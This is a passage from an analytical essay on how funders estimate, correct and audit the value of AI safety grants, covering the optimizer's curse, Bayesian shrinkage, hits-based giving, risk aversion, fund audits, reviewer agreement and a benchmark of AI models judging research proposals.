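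Even when the arithmetic is right, the framework does little to distinguish individual grants. It may persuade a donor that AI safety needs more money than some better-funded cause, but two grants within AI safety have much the same importance and neglectedness, and differ mostly in their people and plans. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2023) offered relative values as an alternative to the rubric that Animal Charity Evaluators used for its charities. Relative values are ratios, so an evaluator has to decide whether one project is twice or fifty times as good as another, a decision they can avoid with a ten-point scale.

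### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell publishes its estimates and lets readers change the inputs. In a September 2025 forum question, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety charities. For several years the closest equivalent was an annual review by a writer called Larks, but it contained no concrete measures of impact and ended in 2021.

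Dickens answered that nobody could estimate a charity's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs and the results would vary widely. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who had worked at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date quickly, because a line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates, and that people disagree on philosophical questions such as how to value future generations.

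Chen's reasons had more to do with people than with method. Few people are good at this kind of analysis, and fewer want to criticise colleagues publicly in a small field. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy and Longview gain little by publishing their reasoning, and risk embarrassment if they do. A Longview staff member replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, and offered its advice to donors giving more than $100,000 a year, so a donor with $5,000 has no access to that analysis.

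*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, a post from earlier in 2025, shows how hard it is for an outsider to start comparing projects. It identified more than 50 organisations in about 20 hours of work. It separated groups that check whether AI is safe to release from groups that try to make it safe, then narrowed the second set to 13 that might help with superintelligent systems. Six of the 13 were publicly seeking donations, but the post could not rank them. Prospective donors worried about adverse selection, and nothing public showed whether large funders had turned the six down. The post asked Open Philanthropy and Longview to publish more of their reasons.

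Despite his doubts, Dickens thinks people should put more numbers on their beliefs. AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested a compromise in which an evaluator states a worldview and estimates what another $1 million would achieve if that worldview is right. Donors who expect human-level AI within three years could then use a different list from those who expect it in thirty.

The strongest case for publishing estimates comes from the video comparison. Within a week of publication, creators had corrected viewing figures and costs by factors of three to ten. Private estimates at large foundations presumably contain errors of that size too, but the people who could correct them never see them. Zabel's objections count against a single ranking of every organisation, but they matter much less when comparing ten video channels or five training programmes, because the main uncertainties about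 AI affect every option in much the same way.

When asked in April 2026 whether Manifund had published anything more, Chen pointed to the video estimates and said nothing else was planned. He added that grantmaking.ai was looking for people to do this kind of analysis on a larger scale.

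## Errors in the estimates and how funders allow for them

All these methods produce estimates with large errors. Random errors don't cancel out over many grants, because a fund chooses the projects with the highest estimates. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the evaluator overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an option chosen for its high estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

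### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly 10 units of good per dollar, and an evaluator's estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of about 4 units. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 16, so a fund that picks that project will expect about 16 units per dollar and get 10. With three projects the highest estimate would average 13.4, and with 200, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, about 21.

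The curse also applies when projects differ in value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen project, which is the one with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best project's and a true value no higher. Since the best project's estimate is right on average, the chosen project's estimate must be either too high on average or exactly right on average.

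The expected disappointment, or how far the chosen project falls short of its estimate on average, is smaller when the projects' true values are further apart. With three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures as a correction, because a simulation error had made their original figure for the first case, 0.22, too low.

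When funders compare AI safety projects with each other, errors shared by all the estimates matter less than errors specific to one. If an evaluator uses the same probability of AI catastrophe for every project, a mistake in it raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't favor any one project. The mistake does affect comparisons between AI safety projects and mosquito nets.

The curse is worst when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose ten projects are equally good, but the errors are four times as large for the five from new organisations as for the five from established ones. A project from a new organisation will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. So a fund that ranks projects by uncorrected estimates tends to choose the ones it knows least about.

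### Correcting an estimate

The standard remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which describes what the evaluator would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the calculation is short:

```
Weight on the estimate = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Corrected centre       = prior centre + weight × (estimate − prior centre)

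Corrected variance     = weight × error variance
```

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Projects may differ by factors of ten or more, so a logarithmic scale makes sense for this calculation. Let 0 be the median project, 1 a project ten times as good and 3 one a thousand times as good. Suppose the prior has a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the median. An evaluator then estimates that a project is a thousand times as good as the median, with a standard error of 2, or a factor of 100.

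The weight on the estimate is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected centre is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on the log10 scale. The project is therefore as likely to be above as below 10^0.6, or about 4 times the median project, compared with the 1,000 times claimed.

However, the project's average value is much higher than 4 because there is a small chance that it is extremely valuable. On this scale the average is 10 to the power of (centre + 1.15 × variance). The corrected variance is 0.8, which gives an average of about 33. Half of that average comes from a 2% chance that the project is worth more than about 280 times as much as the median project. The project also has a 25% chance of being worse than the median project.

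| Estimate, as a multiple of the median project | Standard error, in powers of ten | Median after correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 251 | 427 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| No estimate | | 1 | 14 |

The project with the rough thousandfold estimate has a higher average value than the one with the reliable tenfold estimate (33 against 10), but a lower median (4 against 8.7). A project that nobody has evaluated averages 14, so an evaluator who took these averages literally would rather fund a project picked at random than one with good evidence that it is ten times as good as the median.

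Few evaluators would accept that, and the most likely problem is the prior's long tail of extremely good projects, which nobody has observed. Suppose the median project removes one basis point of risk for $100 million, and the evaluator doubts that any $1 million grant could remove more than one basis point. Then no grant could be more than 100 times as good as the median. Counting every value above 100 as 100 cuts the rough project's average from 33 to 16.

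The prior's width matters too. David Barry, commenting on a GiveWell post, started from a published estimate that a treatment saved a life for $100 and assumed this came from the top 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if charities' cost-effectiveness spans four powers of ten, but for $260 if it spans only one.

A fund can infer the width of its prior from the estimates themselves. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.24 powers of ten and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the true values have a standard deviation of about 1. The fund can measure the errors by having two evaluators rate the same projects independently,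 although this misses any mistakes they share.

### Should donors believe the averages?

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should not rank charities by formulas full of guesses. He compared doing so to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site he cites avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 stars each to every beer. With that adjustment, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

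Karnofsky also worried that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, charities have an incentive to quote an impressive theoretical figure and hide anything that might lower it.

One of his results came from a calculation by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Suppose the value of a typical action is around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with a standard error that is also X. The corrected value is X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Once X is above 1, larger claims get lower corrected values. This is a response to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused.

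The same reasoning works only partly on a logarithmic scale, although Karnofsky thought it would work there too. With the prior used above, a project claimed to be a thousand times as good, with an error of three powers of ten, has an average value of 22 after adjustment. For a millionfold claim with an error of six powers of ten, the average is 19. As the claims and their errors grow together, the average falls towards 14, the average for an unevaluated project, rather than towards zero.

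Karnofsky did not want donors to run these formulas on real charities. He thought a stated intuition was usually more accurate than a formula that left out most of what the evaluator knew. He also gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated arguments. In the example, four independent estimates of a thousandfold advantage would halve the error and raise the average from 33 to 119. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need correcting but replied that donors should still choose the highest expected value, provided they calculate it correctly. He thought neither a normal nor a logarithmic prior fitted cases like the mugging.

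*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013) is the fullest reply, and was funded by MIRI, which works on existential risk from AI. Kaas warned that the correction counts the prior twice if the estimator has already lowered a figure that looked too good to be true. He also thought a normal prior was far too confident. Such a prior makes a project ten standard deviations above the average about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Yet vaccination in poor countries saves hundreds of times more lives per dollar than typical spending in rich ones, a difference that a normal prior would treat as almost impossible.

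Kaas then treated an estimate as either right or worthless. He used Anna Salamon's estimate, from a talk, that AI risk research saved eight lives per dollar in expectation, about 10,000 times as many as the best aid charities. On that assumption, the research would be the better choice even if the estimate had only a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

That margin has since shrunk a great deal. At today's population, eight lives per dollar is equivalent to $100,000 per basis point, an eighteenth of the lowest cost in Sempere's range for the AI safety community. At Sempere's median of $26.7 million, saving a present life costs about $33, so donating matches mosquito nets if the estimate has a one in 150 chance of being right. At $333 million, the chance must be about one in 12. A donor who also values future generations can accept much lower odds, but one who counts only people now alive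 has to trust the estimate quite a lot.

Karnofsky agreed with the claim in the title of Kaas's post. He objected only to charities whose whole case was that a tiny chance of saving the world is worth paying for. He also argued that ordinary aid has a small chance of large long-run benefits, which comparisons like this one leave out.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Karnofsky argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said Open Philanthropy would consider grants with more than a 90% chance of failing. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good in expectation as one of the same size that is certain to prevent 500. Governments and companies find such bets hard to justify to voters and shareholders, so philanthropists may be the only ones willing to fund them.

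Karnofsky's objection in 2011 was to trusting weak evidence, so the hits-based approach is not necessarily a reversal. It tries to replace a formula with deep knowledge of a field and the people in it, and that knowledge reduces the error that the correction has to allow for. But the post describing the approach also accepted that staff would sometimes want to fund projects that many of their friends supported and few outsiders did. Friends' estimates are not independent, so Karnofsky's 2011 rule implies that agreement among four friends should count for much less than agreement among four independent estimates.

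Coefficient Giving has since become more cautious. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, an update of the 2016 post, says staff suspect their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer less risky grants. Alexander Berger writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but has since found strong medium-risk ones, such as grants for policy advocacy and scientific research.

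Hits are also hard for a small fund to find. If each grant has an independent 5% chance of being a hit, a fund that makes 20 grants has a 36% chance of getting none. With 50 grants, the chance is still 8%.

### Are payoffs in AI safety heavy-tailed?

Payoffs are heavy-tailed if a few projects produce most of the total value. The usual evidence for heavy tails is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, which people commonly credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. We can't tell from these cases how often such successes happen, because nobody has counted the similar projects that failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this survivorship bias, though he thought his examples came from a fairly small pool of projects.

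In AI safety, the spread of expert estimates is not much help in judging how much the value of research really varies, because errors widen the spread too. In Sempere's exercise, one researcher put the ratio between the best and worst pieces of research at about 100,000, and another put it at several trillion. At least one of them was wrong by a factor of thousands, so a lot of the spread must be error.

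Measured results are better evidence but cover only intermediate steps. The Siliconversations video about emailing representatives produced more than 17 times as many emails per view as the Rational Animations video, but it was also the one devoted to asking viewers to send them. Open Philanthropy's early grant to MATS looks very successful. The programme has trained hundreds of people, and Berger reports that over 80% of them went on to work in AI safety and security. It is unknown how many would have done so anyway or how much their work has reduced the risk.

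There is fair evidence that some projects produce many times more people, papers or attention per dollar than others. This supports a prior with a standard deviation of perhaps one power of ten, but it gives almost no information about whether the 2% of cases that accounted for half the average in the worked example exist.

### Projects that may do harm

Shrinking an estimate towards that of a typical project does not help if the project increases the risk. A safety technique can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and a campaign can make governments more interested in building powerful AI than in restraining it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, adds that researchers who imagine the worst uses of a technology to guard against them may produce a blueprint for people who want to cause harm.

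Even a small chance of harm can remove most of a project's value. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of removing 10 microdooms, an 87% chance of doing nothing and a 3% chance of adding 20 microdooms. On average, the benefit is 1 microdoom and the harm subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.4. If the chance of harm were 5%, the average benefit would be zero. The rough thousandfold project averaged 33, but if there is a 35% chance that its effect is equally large and harmful, the average falls to about 10, no better than the reliable tenfold project.

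People in the field also disagree about which projects are harmful. Some MATS graduates work at leading AI companies. A donor will count this as a benefit if they think safety staff make those companies more careful, and as a harm if they think safety staff mainly help the companies release stronger systems sooner. Kaas reports that Karnofsky once thought extra money for MIRI could do harm because he considered its approach to building safe AI unnecessarily dangerous. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to the organisation Karnofsky used to run, gave MIRI $10 million.

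Coefficient Giving's staff consider how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided. They use the worst case to decide how much to investigate before going ahead. Since almost any ambitious project could do some damage, the possibility of harm is a better reason to ask more questions than to reject a project. The ARM Fund also screens for harm, and Longview's staff write down the best case against each grant. The most useful check is probably to ask people who are likely to oppose the project, because applicants' references rarely mention harm. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a funder should do this even if its own estimate is favourable.

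### When no probabilities can be defended

Sometimes an evaluator cannot tell whether the chance of harm is 3% or 30%. Philosophers call this uncertainty cluelessness when it concerns an action's overall effects, including distant ones nobody can foresee. One response is to calculate the result under several models and see whether the choice of grant changes. The numbers below are invented and show units of good per dollar.

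| Project | Technical fixes decide the outcome | Policy decides the outcome | AI develops slowly | Safety work speeds up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tool | 12 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Policy campaign | 1 | 15 | 2 | −1 |
| Training programme | 6 | 5 | 9 | −2 |
| Conference | 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

The conference is worse than the training programme under every model, so the fund can reject it without assigning probabilities to the models. If the four models are equally likely, the training programme is best, with an average of 4.5. The policy campaign is better if the second model has a probability above 27% and the other three are equally likely. The fund therefore only has to decide whether that probability is above 27%, which is easier than choosing an exact figure. If it cannot decide, it can split the money between the training programme and the policy campaign.

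Ben-Haim, an engineer who doubts that anyone knows the probabilities the Bayesian correction requires, suggests choosing the option that can withstand the largest error and still be good enough. An option's robustness is its estimated value minus the minimum acceptable value, divided by the size of a typical error. Suppose a speculative project has an estimate of 30 and a typical error of 20, and a proven one has an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 2. If the fund's minimum is 5, the speculative project's robustness is 1.25 and the proven one's is 2.5, so the fund would choose the proven one. If the minimum is 9, the robustness values are 1.05 and 0.5, so it would choose the speculative one. The method requires no probabilities, but it does require the size of a typical error, which is often a guess too.

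The disagreement may also be about values. A donor may not know how to weigh animals against people, or future people against present ones. Karnofsky (2016) proposed worldview diversification, or dividing money among several sets of moral and factual assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and a view that includes animals. Coefficient Giving argues that these worldviews may have no common scale, that each has a limited number of excellent opportunities, and that working on several makes it easier to change course.

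Limited opportunities can give a donor reason to split money between approaches. Suppose a donor gives one approach a 70% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, and each doubling of spending on the right approach does the same amount of good. The best split of $10 million is then $7 million and $3 million. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, all $10 million should go to the first approach. A small donor's gift hardly changes how much the next dollar achieves, so small donors have little reason to split. Coefficient Giving says they can sensibly choose a single area.

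Coefficient Giving admits that splitting its money between worldviews fails to maximise impact by any single standard. It also points out that philanthropists don't go bankrupt if they back the wrong cause, so they lack an investor's main reason to diversify. Because existential risk from AI falls under one of its four worldviews, the split doesn't help it choose between AI safety projects.

### Risk aversion

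Expected value doesn't account for how a donor feels about risk. Pettigrew describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but many people would find it reasonable to choose the first. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Pettigrew uses, a risk-averse person gives each improvement on the worst outcome less weight than its probability. If Sheila squares the probability, the second reserve is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is less than the 49 she is certain to see at the first.

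The effect of risk aversion on the value of AI safety grants depends on what the donor is averse to. A donor who dislikes making no difference might square a grant's one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which makes the grant a million times less valuable. A donor who dislikes bad outcomes for the world would instead square humanity's chance of survival. If that chance is 90%, each microdoom removed becomes 1.8 times as valuable. Rethink Priorities similarly concluded in its 2023 work on risk attitudes that aversion to the worst outcomes can favour work on existential risk, while aversion to making no difference counts against it. Campaigns for cage-free hens did well under nearly every attitude it tested.

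Pettigrew argues that aversion to bad outcomes can also count against preventing extinction, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. He considers a long happy future, a mediocre one, extinction within a century, and a long miserable future in which, for example, a small group enslaves everyone else. Money spent to make a long happy future more likely unavoidably raises the chance of a long miserable one slightly as well.

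Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long happy future is worth 100, a mediocre one 10, early extinction 1 and a long miserable future −100, and that their probabilities are 10%, 60%, 29% and 1%. In Pettigrew's model, a gift lowers the chance of early extinction by six in a billion. It raises the chance of the long happy future by three in a billion, the mediocre one by two and the long miserable one by one. The gift's expected value is +214 billionths of a unit. If the donor instead squares the probability of doing at least as well as each future, the gift is worth −83 billionths, and one that made a peaceful extinction more likely would be worth more. Pettigrew also argues that morality requires donors to use the risk attitudes of the people affected, with extra weight on the cautious, so this would apply even to donors who don't mind risk themselves. He accepts that many will find the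 conclusion troubling, and he examines ways to resist it.

The result depends on how much the gift raises the chance of a miserable future. In this example, the gift is worthwhile if it raises that chance by less than about a fifth as much as it raises the chance of the long happy future, whereas Pettigrew assumes a third. The donor could also fund work that makes a miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely, such as developing rules against a small group using AI to seize power. A risk-averse donor should value such work highly.

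Sheila's choice may have a simpler explanation, such as the regret she would feel after seeing no birds. A deeper objection is that the theory recommends ending humanity to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future, which is a worse problem than the one it was meant to solve. Pettigrew replies that expected value also gives answers most people reject, such as preferring a one in 10¹⁴ increase in humanity's chance of surviving a billion years to saving a million lives now. That weakens the objection, but it does not show that squaring probabilities, or any similar method, is the right way to be cautious on behalf of everyone else.

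### Buying information

A fund can also spend money to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose each of ten projects has a one in ten chance of producing 100 units of value per dollar and otherwise produces nothing. Dividing $1 million equally among them gives 10 units per dollar on average. If the fund instead spends $20,000 on a pilot of each project, and the pilots reveal which ones work, it can put the remaining $800,000 into one that does. The chance that at least one works is 65%, so the average rises to 52 units per dollar.

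The gain depends on how much a pilot reveals. If half of the worthless projects also look promising afterwards, the average falls to about 15. AI safety is closer to this case, because a pilot can show that a team finishes its work and that somebody uses it, but not that the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

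## How well grant decisions have turned out

Judging a grant afterwards is harder than testing a project with a pilot before the main grant. A funder can ask whether the project went well, whether backing it was right given what was known then, or whether the money made the difference, and the answers may not match. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI risk, and his average audience then grew fivefold, which is a good outcome. But Miles also had about $12,000 a year from small donors and might have made many of the same videos without the grant. The grant could still have been a sensible bet if the videos had done badly.

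### Going back over old grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what became of the projects the LTFF funded in November 2018 and April 2019. At least two years after each grant, he searched Google and two online forums for the grantee and judged the project's results against what he thought the fund could have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of possible conflicts of interest.

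| Result | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. They received 41% of the money. Both figures are a little better than the "30 to 40%" that Sempere gives in his comments. The success rate could be anywhere from 39%, if the six unknown grants and the five he left out all failed, to 79%, if they all succeeded. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the quiet grantees, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

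Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The figures aren't enough to tell whether it was, because a fund that hopes for rare big successes could do well with a 20% success rate or badly with an 80% one. Sempere also didn't look at rejected applicants, so his review doesn't show whether the managers chose better than a random draw from the same applications would have.

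The two cases Sempere published show how much each grade depends on guesswork. Miles's nine videos after the grant averaged 107,000 views. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view and thought that even 30 cents, after allowing for Miles's other income, would be cheap. He wrote that the real question was whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, and that he couldn't tell. The other grant, $50,000, went to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. That is evidence that the grant made a difference, but it comes from the person who received the money.

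Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, though with only 17 graded grants this is weak evidence at most. A fund could use this pattern to choose grants, but that would favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid first.

He kept the grant-by-grant version private because a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one could do so unfairly. Some of the fund's managers read it and found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had done such a review. The fund doesn't seem to have published a systematic review of its own before it closed. It warned donors, in a text also posted on Manifund, that it had no robust way of knowing whether success on measures such as public support or research progress would improve the long-term future.

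In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed just over 200 people who it thought were likely to do valuable work on long-term risks, and asked what had influenced them. This kind of survey can reveal a programme's effect years later. But everyone surveyed had entered the field or come close to it, so the survey misses anyone the same programmes put off. If 60 respondents credit a fellowship, the funder also needs to know how many of them would have entered the field without it, and the respondents can only guess.

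### Outside audits

In 2023 Giving What We Can audited the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, spending about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

According to *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), the auditors read nearly the full case for several of the Longview fund's grants, summaries written for donors for the rest, and some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. They were impressed by Longview's network of advisers and by how seriously its staff considered the case against each grant. They checked one technical grant for missing considerations or bad inferences and found nothing significant, but they had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

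The auditors took much else on trust. They saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then turned down, so they learned little about its rejections. They were confident that Longview coordinated with other funders but hadn't checked detailed examples. They had no deep expertise in the subject and brought in outside reviewers only at the end. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, which Townsend states at the start. It had launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written the fund's public reports until partway through the audit.

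The LTFF audit was more critical. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process, but needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants sooner. Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement, but added that this didn't mean its grants were more cost-effective. The auditors found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an additional dollar, and recommended both.

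Giving What We Can judged whether the funds made good decisions, and its standard was modest. It had first wanted evaluators that reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Its reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it was read literally, so it settled for funds to which it knew no clearly better alternative. It had examined two funds in this field and called both "top-rated".

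Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists grants totaling a little over $2 million by July 2026, split evenly between the two funds. These grants still relied on the 2023 audits, although the LTFF's chair, income and threshold had all changed since the period those audits covered.

Now that both funds are closing, Giving What We Can recommends no fund that specialises in AI risk. It still calls its own Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want their giving to follow its research. Donations that reached that fund before October 2026 go to the closing funds' last grant rounds. Some later donations may go to Longview's nuclear weapons fund, if that passes its evaluation, and the rest will wait for audits in early 2027. So if a donor gives in December to reduce AI risk, the money will probably sit in an account for months. The organisation lists the Transformative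 AI Fund and Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks as promising but unevaluated. If no fund passes in 2027, the researchers expect to choose projects themselves with expert help. Few other organisations could fill the gap, since Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*.

### Would other evaluators have chosen the same projects?

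A fund can check whether its choices depend on who read the application, even without knowing how its grants turned out. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

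All 25 applications had eventually won funding, however. Reviewers may agree well about which applications are hopeless and still disagree about how to rank the good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, showed that measured agreement can fall to zero when a study includes only strong applications, even if reviewers agree over the full range. A fund with far more good applications than money mostly has to choose among strong applications, where reviewers disagree.

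The closest evidence for AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which compared AI models' judgements of research proposals with those of human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 short proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often two researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals addressing the same question was better.

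| Judgements compared | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| First researcher strongly confident, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| First researcher strongly confident, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| As above, and scores at least 2 points apart | 19 | 83% |

Agreement was 53%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement rose clearly only when the researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. If scores follow a normal distribution, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. The average of ten researchers' scores would then have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of ten others'.

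These conditions made the proposals hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, and the researchers' software had already removed the weaker drafts, so quality again varied little. Nobody could consider the applicant's record, which is often the best evidence a fund has. But the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is close to the nine minutes available to a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) evaluator who looked at every application in 2026. Some of the gap between tracks in SFF's 2025 round may be noise of this kind.

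Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can catch such mistakes. But 23% came from different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading won't remove these disagreements, and a fund's choice of evaluators partly determines the judgments it gets.

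Some science funders respond with a partial lottery, in which they fund the clearly best applications, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery for its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties. With 100 applications and money for 20, a panel might be sure of 8 winners and 60 rejections, and choose the other 12 by lot from the remaining 32. The panel saves the hours it would have spent ranking those 32, and loses little if its ranking would have been close to chance.

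No fund for catastrophic AI risk seems to have tried choosing grants by lottery. Their managers would probably object that a lottery ignores the judgement of a single evaluator who strongly favours a project, which both the LTFF and the S-Process were designed to protect. A fund could let each evaluator choose one project to be funded without entering the lottery.

### AI as an evaluator

The TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals about which one researcher had a strong, clear preference after discussion. Other researchers' scores matched this preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time when set to think as long as possible, and 48% at low effort. The other models scored about 41% or higher. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5 only just beat chance and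 the other models didn't.

Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs.

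In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the humans had talked over their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the researchers conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader thought neither the humans nor the models had enough time, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web.

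The researchers thought future models could close the gap with humans, but the first reported rerun showed no sign of this. In November, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

The test measures whether a model shares experts' preferences. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could in principle be right. A fund would need some evidence of that before letting a model rank its applications. SFF evaluators already rely on AI summaries. Summarizing is a different task from ranking, but a summary that omits an application's one unusual detail can decide the outcome just as a low score can.

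### Near misses

A fellowship could also measure the counterfactual effect of its grants by comparing applicants just above and just below its cutoff. If scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, the two groups should be much alike apart from the money. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) made this comparison for Dutch early-career researchers. Over the next eight years, those just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, partly because the rejected applicants stopped applying for other grants. An AI safety fund might be having the same effect on people it narrowly rejects.

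The LTFF had the data to compare the people it funded with similar applicants it rejected. When its threshold rose after November 2022, it began rejecting people whose scores would have won them money a month earlier. Nobody seems to have followed up on them. The comparison would be biased, because the collapse of FTX that raised the threshold also removed other funders. Applicants rejected that winter had fewer other places to apply, which would make the grants look more important than they are in a normal year.

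Sample size is also a problem. Suppose 60% of the funded group are still working on AI safety two years later, against 50% of the unfunded group. A fund would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the gap were 65% to 35%, 40 in each would be enough. The LTFF approved 159 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, and only some were close to the funding cutoff, so it could have detected large effects within a few years but not small ones. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would allow the same comparison with less doubt about whether the groups were alike.

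MATS, the researcher training programme, has about 120 fellows in each cohort, enough to study whether its selection process identifies people who later do good research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* instead examines whether a test used in selection predicts which applicants get ranked. In the test, applicants assess an imaginary research direction. About 394 of some 600 applicants who reached the third stage for empirical research in summer 2026 took it. Because the analysis compares one judgement made during selection with another, it can't show who later did good research.

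### Forecasts that someone checks

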